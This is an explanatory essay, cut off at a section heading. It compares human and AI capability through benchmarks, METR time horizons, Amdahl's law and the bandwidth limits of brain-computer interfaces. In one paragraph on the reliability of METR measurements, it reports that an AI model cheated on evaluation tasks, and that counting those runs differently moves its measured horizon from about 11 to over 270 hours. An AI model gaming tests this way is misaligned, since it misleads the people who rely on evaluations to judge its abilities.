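# Human and AI capability compared, and whether human augmentation still matters

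## What does it mean to say that an AI is more capable than a person?

Human augmentation is anything that raises what a person can do, including software, implants, drugs, and changes to the brain or the genes. Machines are doing more and more of the mental work that people used to do, and some supporters of augmentation hope it could help people keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI), or at least keep control of it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what separates people from machines, and researchers disagree about this. Some point to intelligence, while others point to the slow connection between a brain and a computer, to tools and accumulated knowledge, or to the speed of software and the ease of copying it.

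The disagreement is hard to follow because its central claim, that AI is or soon will be more capable than people, leaves out most of the information needed to check it. Capability is how well a person or system performs a given task with stated time, money and tools. Changing any of those conditions can change which performs better.

### Which person, and which AI?

The time limit alone can determine whether an AI or a person scores higher on a task. *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI could reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and compared o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with people working on the same papers. o1 scored higher at the start but mostly stopped improving after the first hour. The people began slowly, perhaps because they were still reading. They were still behind at hour five but pulled ahead after 24 hours. o1 is long obsolete, so the 24-hour mark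 means little now.

The tools each side can use matter as much. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, can build other agents for a simulated business client. The agent ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8. Two people also attempted each task, with about four hours to spend, and they could use a coding assistant running on the same model. On most tasks the better of the two people beat the agent. The comparison is rough because it sets the better of two human attempts against an average of three machine attempts, which favours the people, and counts only successful machine attempts, which favours the agent. The "human baseline" was a person with access to a strong AI, and a reader who assumed the person worked unaided would misjudge both sides. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models,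 asks developers to disclose how many people took part, how long they had and what resources they could use.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the argument that AI threatens human survival, says that AI should be compared with a person who has state-of-the-art tools, including AI tools, rather than with an unaided person. An agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who already had image generators. By this standard, "human level" rises as tools improve.

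A firm and humanity as a whole are higher standards of comparison than a single person. A firm can do things that none of its employees could do alone, but much of its cleverness works more slowly than a person's. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion post about forms of superintelligence, gives the example of the retailer Target, which can stop a petty thief as quickly as a person could, but only because someone is already standing there. The planning that put them there may have taken months or years.

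People sometimes compare an AI with humanity as a whole without noticing. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that no single brain performs every task as well as the best person at that task, so a machine that did would match the whole population of brains rather than one of them. For a fair comparison, the page suggests counting the cost of a task as the labour of the one person who does it, not the cost of maintaining the human race. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower bar, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, it proposes reporting the percentage of that sample that an AI system outperforms. A system could beat the sample's median on all ten and still be far worse at surgery than a good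 surgeon.

What counts as "the AI" varies just as widely. It can be a model writing a single reply in one go, with no chance to look anything up, or an agent built on the same model that can search, run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, built-in tools included, because that is what people will actually use and because the parts are often hard to separate. They concede that, awkwardly, the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

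At the large end, "an AI" can mean many instances, or running copies, of a model. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, cites a forecast in which hundreds of millions of agents compress a decade of research into a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how good each copy is separately from how many copies can run. In that model, better AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do, while more efficient AI acts like population growth because the same computers can run more automated researchers.

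Much confusion comes from comparing an individual with a group. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, a reader objected that it had compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd. This puts the model at a disadvantage, since the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine that outperforms one person would also outperform a large group. AI Impacts argues that nobody should expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, observe that benchmarks typically compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, and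 they want researchers to measure what the two achieve together.

### A brilliant person alone in a forest

Even with the units fixed, intelligence, capability and power are easy to confuse. Suppose a brilliant physicist is alone in a forest with no equipment. She is as intelligent as she was the day before. Her capability depends on the task. She can still work through a proof in her head, though less well than on paper, but she is bad at finding food and cannot run an experiment. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, tools and allies as well as on thinking. She has lost almost all of her power because she no longer has the colleagues, budget and electricity supply she had in her laboratory.

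The example is adapted from Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation with Lukas Gloor about the statement that intelligence is humanity's only advantage over lions. Vinding (2017) called the statement simplistic in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*. In Gloor's version of the example, a lion eats Einstein, but not necessarily the local hunter who knows how to keep lions away. Similarly, Gloor says that a superintelligence in the Stone Age might run out of electricity before it achieved anything.

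Baumann and Gloor also disagreed about what to call "intelligence". Gloor was willing to use the word for the capacity to achieve goals, which grows with education and tools. Baumann preferred to keep it for innate cognitive ability and call the rest power, and suspected that part of their dispute was merely semantic. His usage is close to that of the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Matuschak records this definition in *Rich Sutton*, in notes on an essay by that AI researcher. Here it is most useful to treat intelligence as general thinking ability, which a person or system brings to every task, and to count tools, money and allies separately. The physicist took her intelligence into the forest but left nearly everything else behind. "Innate" fits AI badly, since a model gets its abilities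 from training, but the distinction between intelligence and other resources still applies.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as a matter of how many different goals a system can use information to reach, and in how many different settings. They see no neutral way to weigh these goals and settings against each other, so any formula that ranked all minds on one scale would have a rival, about as plausible, that ranked them differently. They expect AI to stay uneven, superhuman at some things and surprisingly poor at others. If they are right, "more intelligent than a person" is a rough summary of many separate comparisons, and which of them matter depends on the job.

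The term superintelligence avoids some of this difficulty because it requires superiority in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", explicitly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of, so a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify. Companies and the scientific community do things no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and are much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation.

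Bostrom later worded this slightly differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the system "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He also imagines a machine that first equals one human, then equals the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally goes far beyond that, which he calls strong superintelligence. The first and last stages are very far apart, so a machine that has beaten the best individual in every field is not enough to support an argument that needs a machine stronger than civilisation.

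### Three models and a fourth source of difference

Explanations of why some agents achieve more than others fall into three rough groups. One is the intelligence-based model, the view that differences in thinking ability explain most differences in what agents achieve. On this view, tools and money are mostly consequences of intelligence, because a mind that thinks well enough will get hold of them. Its supporters' favourite evidence is that people are somewhat like chimpanzees but much smarter, and people decide what happens to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about this analogy, calls it compelling but criticises it for resting on a single case.

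In the interface-based model, people may think well enough, but they are limited mainly by how slowly information passes between their brains and their computers. The bandwidth of this link is the number of bits it carries per second. Elon Musk is the model's best-known advocate. *Human–AI symbiosis*, an entry in an unofficial wiki about him, quotes his 2024 estimate that a person's output, averaged over a whole day, is below one bit per second. His company Neuralink makes brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it. Its first aim is medical, but Fortune (2024) reported that it also plans to give patients a "communication data rate" above what people normally have.

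According to the tool-based model, capability comes mostly from tools, culture and accumulated knowledge. An average person today can do things that no Stone Age genius could, because billions of other people have spent centuries making those things possible. Baumann says humans have the advantage over lions because the lions were unlucky, and no one worked to make them more powerful. An AI's capability would then depend on how much it could draw on these same resources, whether by reading or by getting access to factories, laboratories and bank accounts.

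These labels sort arguments, and the people who make those arguments rarely use them. People also don't fit the labels well. Gloor, for example, calls general intelligence the most crucial factor, but he also thinks it is far more useful in an environment full of tools.

Speed, copying and scale are a fourth source of difference, whichever of the three models is right. By Bostrom's comparison, which AI Impacts repeats, a computer's clock ticks about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Software is also far easier to copy than a brain. A copy is no smarter than the original and has no better tools, but a thousand copies can work on a thousand parts of a problem at once if the problem can be divided that way.

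### Amdahl's law

How much all that speed is worth depends on the part of the job it does not reach. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give its modern form. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Here *p* is the fraction of the job's original time taken by the part that was improved. If that part took 90 minutes of a 100-minute job, *p* is 0.9. The number *s* is how many times faster that part now runs. If the original duration is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p* and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. The new duration is the sum of these two, and the formula divides the old duration by the new one.

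The overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. Hill and Marty work out the case where 99% of a computation can run in parallel. It runs 72 times faster with 256 processors and 91 times faster with 1,024. Quadrupling the processors increases the speed by only about a quarter, and no number of processors can make the computation more than 100 times faster.

Liang applies the formula for processors to AI agents, using the share of decisions that need human judgement as 1 − *p*. The law assumes that the job stays the same, but it often changes. People with faster machines tend to take on bigger jobs, and *p* rises as AI improves.

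The same arithmetic applies to improving people, and the choice of model affects which improvements are worth funding. Someone who believes the intelligence-based model should want better brains, through genes, drugs or other means. A believer in the interface-based model should want better links, and a believer in the tool-based model should want better tools, which now include AI. A living brain has no way to gain the advantages of speed and copying short of whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. Each remedy helps only with the share of the work it affects. If an engineer spends a fifth of her working time typing and reading, an implant that made both instantaneous would speed up her work by a quarter at most.

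## How much does higher intelligence explain?

A drawing is the easiest way to understand the intelligence-based model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used to show audiences a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life, and then a longer line. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end of the longer line, which continues far to the right of Einstein. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and Yudkowsky supposes that only minor genetic differences separate them. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about superhuman AI, describes the distance from the village idiot to Einstein as tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to the village idiot.

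The argument depends mostly on the empty stretch at the right of the line. If the line ended just past Einstein, AI could catch up with the best people but never get far ahead of them. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level a temporary marker, which evolution set through accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, adds that evolution cannot plan ahead. People were the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is little reason to expect them to be near the best. A machine could fill a warehouse, and engineers could edit its workings in ways that nobody can edit a brain.

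Yudkowsky also argues that human thinking is inefficient. If having an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them a month, and nobody comes close. He says that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

These arguments make it hard to believe that the human mind is the best possible one. They are much weaker evidence of how far intelligence can increase beyond the human level, or of how much more a more intelligent mind would achieve.

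Yudkowsky's drawing is discouraging for enhancement. Test designers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average, is 15. A gain of 15 points would take a person from the middle of the population to above about 84% of it, which could change her whole career but would hardly move her along his line. If machines are advancing along the same line, such a gain, whether from a drug or from choosing among embryos, would only slightly delay the moment they pass her.

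But Yudkowsky's line has no units. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, so IQ points can't measure distance on a scale that includes mice. Yudkowsky says he means distance "in the space of brain designs". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, told him that Einstein belonged far to the right. If distance means achievement, Hofstadter has a good case, because hardly anyone else could have done Einstein's physics. A small difference in brain design can make a large difference in achievement, so enhancement could help science a great deal while doing almost nothing to keep people level with machines.

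### How long AI took to cross the human range

If the human range is narrow, a steadily improving machine should pass through it quickly. AI Impacts checked this by collecting the dates when AI reached human beginner level at a task and when it overtook the best people.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human player. On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, a beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. A 1957 program played at around 800, according to a graph whose source AI Impacts could not find. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating. Go took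 more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 until 2017 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). AI Impacts also gives over 30 years for draughts, and about 20 for AI to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

AI crossed the range of human performance much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the crossing at only three years, from 2012 to 2015. The task was to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. The human standards were rather makeshift, however. The lower one was the median score of five untrained people, 81% correct. The upper one was the score of a single annotator who had learned many of the categories and got 94.9% correct. Nobody devotes a career to this task as grandmasters do to chess. A lifelong specialist might have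 made fewer mistakes, and the crossing would then have taken longer.

Game-playing programs spent decades in a range that the drawing shows as tiny, which is evidence against the drawing. The evidence is weak, because calendar time also depends on how many people work on a problem and how fast their computers improve. Each program could also do only one thing, while Yudkowsky's claim is about thinking in general.

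The chess record supports the other half of his claim, that nothing special happens at the human level. The best programs did not slow down when they passed the best human players. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, bringing the top rating to 3558.

### Mathematics and METR's time horizons

Mathematics is now a clearer case than any game, since it was long a standard example of what only the cleverest people can do. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in his newsletter Noahpinion that the mathematician Terence Tao turned to AI for help understanding the solution. Around the same time AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography. The best models now almost routinely solve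 problems left by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of them.

Single triumphs do not give a rate of progress. For that, many people look to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long skilled professionals take over the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is

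$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people used for comparison have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

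Time horizons have grown very fast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, puts the best horizons at about four minutes in early 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.9 hours in November 2025, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April 2026. By then METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and the uncertainty range for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

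A horizon at which the agent fails half the time is not much use to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. METR therefore also calculates the horizon at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which Metavert finds to be four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours.

METR's data also allow a rough test of the narrow-range claim. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that an error as large as the spread between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the typical difference between two skilled professionals on these tasks therefore equals about four months of AI progress. That fits Yudkowsky's view far better than chess does. But the comparison favours him, because METR hired only skilled people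 and the spread among all adults would be much wider.

The trend is more trustworthy than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler's estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Cheating can distort the horizons far more. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

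Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

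### Is ability one quantity?

All these measurements place minds on a single scale, which critics of the intelligence-based model doubt is possible. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody would call squirrels cleverer than people. Zoologists cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. Kelly compares AI to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

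Defenders of a single scale of intelligence can cite the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise much of this pattern with one number, the common factor. But the common factor describes differences among people, whose brains all have much the same design, and it might reflect general health or schooling as well as a single power of thought. It doesn't guarantee that skills will rise together in a machine that learned them in a completely different way.

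*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a related measurement problem. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has a unit like that. Without one, a phrase such as "a big leap" has no fixed meaning.

Kelly's argument proves less than he wants it to. Even if ability has a hundred dimensions, a system that beat every person on all of them would be more capable however anyone weighted them, and one that beat people on the ninety that matter for a job could do that job. Kelly also expected that a general-purpose mind could never outperform specialised ones, but general-purpose models now solve open problems in mathematics. He could find no measure on which AI was improving exponentially, but METR's horizons do grow exponentially, although they measure the length of tasks rather than intelligence. His description of AI as lopsided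 has proved more accurate.

Even models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares rival models using the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It led in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

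The unevenness comes partly from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as it can for a program or a proof. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

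METR's November update included some work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers marked the designs and judged none of them useful. The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, which seems to conflict with that judgment. Models from a year earlier were clearly below the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

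The most detailed evidence of this unevenness in real work comes from OpenAI, which tracks how coding agents perform on tasks its researchers delegate to them. Its latest results appeared on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), between August and mid-October agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

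Agents also did worse on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due to better ability alone.

These rates are far below what METR's horizons suggest. An agent that completes half of all week-long tasks in METR's set should easily complete four hours of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The gap probably arises partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas real research requires knowing the project and judging what would count as a good result.

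People still supply much of that judgement. OpenAI says in its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that staff set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

### Limits on the returns to intelligence

Even a mind that was better in every respect might not achieve much more, because some problems leave little room for better thinking. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

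Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give a reason why people might already be near that point in many fields. Some events are partly random, and the errors this causes are irreducible, meaning that no forecaster can avoid them. Suppose that an event has probability *p*, given everything anyone could know beforehand, and that a forecaster gives it probability *q*. If forecasts are scored by their squared error, the expected error is

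$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

A forecast's expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true probability and *q* is the forecast. The first term comes from chance, and better thinking can shrink only the second. If the true probability is 0.7, a fairly good forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected error of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple tools. A clear and lasting AI lead over the best human teams would refute this prediction, but rapid improvement that levelled off near their performance would not.

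Chaos limits prediction even where nothing is random. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A better mind could make fuller use of the measurements it has, but the same error growth would soon limit its forecasts too.

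Kelly calls the belief that intelligence is all that progress lacks "thinkism". He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary facts. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Amdahl's law, applied to discovery, implies that if experiments take up half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed.

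How much these limits matter depends on the field. Mathematics has none of them. Nobody needed a new measurement to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians had 87 years to think about it, so they lacked either better thinking or more of it. Chess is similar, since both players see the whole board, yet grandmasters fall at least 650 Elo points short of perfect play.

Better reasoning can also reduce the need for experiments without removing it. Kelly grants that a very capable AI could speed up science, for instance by using simulations to pick the most promising lines of research.

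People also can't easily know in advance which errors are irreducible. Smith notes that linguists searched for decades for simple laws behind human communication and found few. Language models then learned to write fluently, although nobody can fully explain how. He suspects that economics, plasma physics and turbulence contain similar "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any one person to grasp but not for an AI. If he is right, some of what people now attribute to chance follows patterns. Smith thinks an AI could grasp these patterns less because of raw intelligence than because a computer can hold enormous amounts of data at once. A person would not gain that ability from a few more IQ points.

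In mathematics, where progress depends mainly on thinking, AI is already solving problems that the best mathematicians could not, and enhancement that added 15 IQ points would not put a mathematician back ahead of AI for long. Where chance or slow experiments limit progress, extra intelligence helps little, whether in people or AI. Smarter people would be most useful in work that rewards good thinking but offers no quick way to check the answer, such as choosing a research direction or designing a test of AI. Models are still weaker at this work, but they went from clearly below METR's bar to around it within a year, while a child born with genes for higher intelligence would take about twenty years to start work.

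## Is the connection between brain and computer the bottleneck?

If better genes take a generation to have an effect, a quicker way to get more out of existing minds would be useful. In the interface-based model, that way is a faster link between people and their computers.

The idea is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" and wanted to couple them tightly to machines that were fast and accurate but inflexible. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander would formulate a problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The battle would be over by the following week, when the computer took 47 seconds to calculate an answer and printed it on 20 feet of paper.

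In 1957 Licklider tried to track his own working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and telling an assistant how to plot. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then needed only seconds to see what they meant. By Amdahl's law, a machine that did all this preparation instantly would have made him almost seven times as fast (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7).

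Most of that gain would have come from software that searches, calculates and plots, and little of it from a faster connection to his brain. He did complain about how people communicated with computers, since hardly any computer offered anything better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw, and he discussed machines that understood speech. Engineers such as Douglas Engelbart soon began to build better displays and controls, and an ordinary tablet now offers both the shared drawing surface and speech recognition.

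Elon Musk thinks the remaining gap is enormous. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Tim Urban's 2017 post on the blog Wait But Why, sets out Musk's argument. Musk told Urban that people are already cyborgs because their phones and laptops work as an extra layer of the brain. One person with a laptop can outdo a skyscraper full of people with calculators. But information passing between people and their devices has to go through a "tiny straw", which is especially narrow from person to device and got narrower when people went from typing with ten fingers to two thumbs. Musk thought a direct link to the brain could improve on this "by many orders of magnitude".

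He also complained that much of a thought is lost in speech, because speakers compress it into words and listeners have to try to reconstruct it. He suggested that two people with implants could exchange concepts without compressing them.

*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, applies the argument to today's AI. AI keeps getting more capable, but people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet calls this "the bandwidth problem" and separately argues that closer integration would make AI safer.

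A bandwidth chart in Urban's essay, by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, weakens Musk's case because it puts human thinking at 30 bits per second. An expert typist already manages about 10, so if the chart is right, even a perfect link would only triple her output.

### Ten bits per second

The best-known estimate of the speed of human behaviour is lower still. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put it at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The two neuroscientists ask how much uncertainty about a person's next action her choice removes:

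$$I=H(A)-H(A\mid C),\qquad H(A)=-\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i)$$

Here *p*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that she takes action *a*ᵢ in the next second, and *H*(*A*) is the total uncertainty about what she will do. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the task and everything she has done so far, and it counts as noise. If she is typing, the key she hits matters to the task, but how hard she presses it does not.

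An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about ten bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers are not the bottleneck, using contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Competitors split their time about equally between studying and solving, which suggests that their hands are not much slower than their minds. A record holder memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per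 second. The record for memorising binary digits works out at only 5 bits per second.

The figure of a billion bits per second for the senses comes from the eye. Each colour-detecting cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion. Much less reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million. Even the lower estimate is a million times the rate of behaviour.

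The estimate of 10 bits per second is rough. One study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, and reading runs at 28 to 45. Zheng and Meister reply that the speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. Even if they are wrong, the higher numbers would raise the limit only about fourfold.

A more serious criticism comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. As summarised by Xie and Alanwar, they argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection therefore does little to support Musk's case, since Musk wants to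 send a computer his thoughts and decisions rather than the signals that control his balance.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points to a gap in the evidence that helps Musk's case more. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they could miss a faster stream of plans or ideas that never shows in behaviour. The memory contests make such a stream less likely but can't rule it out, because competitors have to store what they see and recall it later.

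### Slow fingers or slow thought?

If thought itself runs at tens of bits per second, a faster connection between brain and computer would go mostly unused. Conscious thinking seems to handle one thing at a time. People who face two tasks at once are delayed in responding to the second. At a party they can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider possible lines of play one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Markus Meister told Scientific American that the reason we think this way is "a deep mystery". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told the magazine that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, which perhaps no amount of neural engineering can bypass.

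Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that we have a rich inner life we cannot express fast enough. A person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though she is thinking all of them. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes were used, so he could use a telephone instead.

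A faster link might add little to ordinary office work. Suppose an analyst takes three hours to write a 1,000-word memo. She types 40 words a minute, so the typing takes 25 minutes. She spends the other 155 minutes reading, working out what she thinks and deciding how to put it. A link that moved finished sentences from her head to the page instantly would save her the 25 minutes, making her 180/155 = 1.16 times as fast. Dictating the memo at a conversational 160 words a minute would take just over six minutes, making her 1.12 times as fast and saving three quarters of the time that the link would.

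The memo also helps explain Musk's later estimate that a person's output, averaged over a day, is below one bit per second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, 1,000 words contain about 5,000 bits. Spread over three hours, that is about half a bit per second. Her average was low because, although she typed at more than three bits per second, most of the time she had nothing ready to type.

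A link that also sent information into the brain could save more time. If she spent an hour of the 155 minutes reading and the link made that instant too, the memo would take 95 minutes and she would be 1.9 times as fast. But most of the effort in reading goes into understanding. Speed readers can get through about 700 words a minute, but they take in less of what they read. An implant that delivered the text faster would have the same problem unless it also did some of the understanding.

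Musk's complaint about language needs a different answer, because a richer message could be worth having even at the same speed. Language does lose a lot. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, while the content behind each entry is private. They cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin", though each person assumed that the others shared their own. These differences also make direct exchange between brains harder. If two people have different concepts of a penguin, a copy of one person's brain activity might mean little in the other's brain, so two people with implants would still need some kind of shared code.

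### What the implants can do

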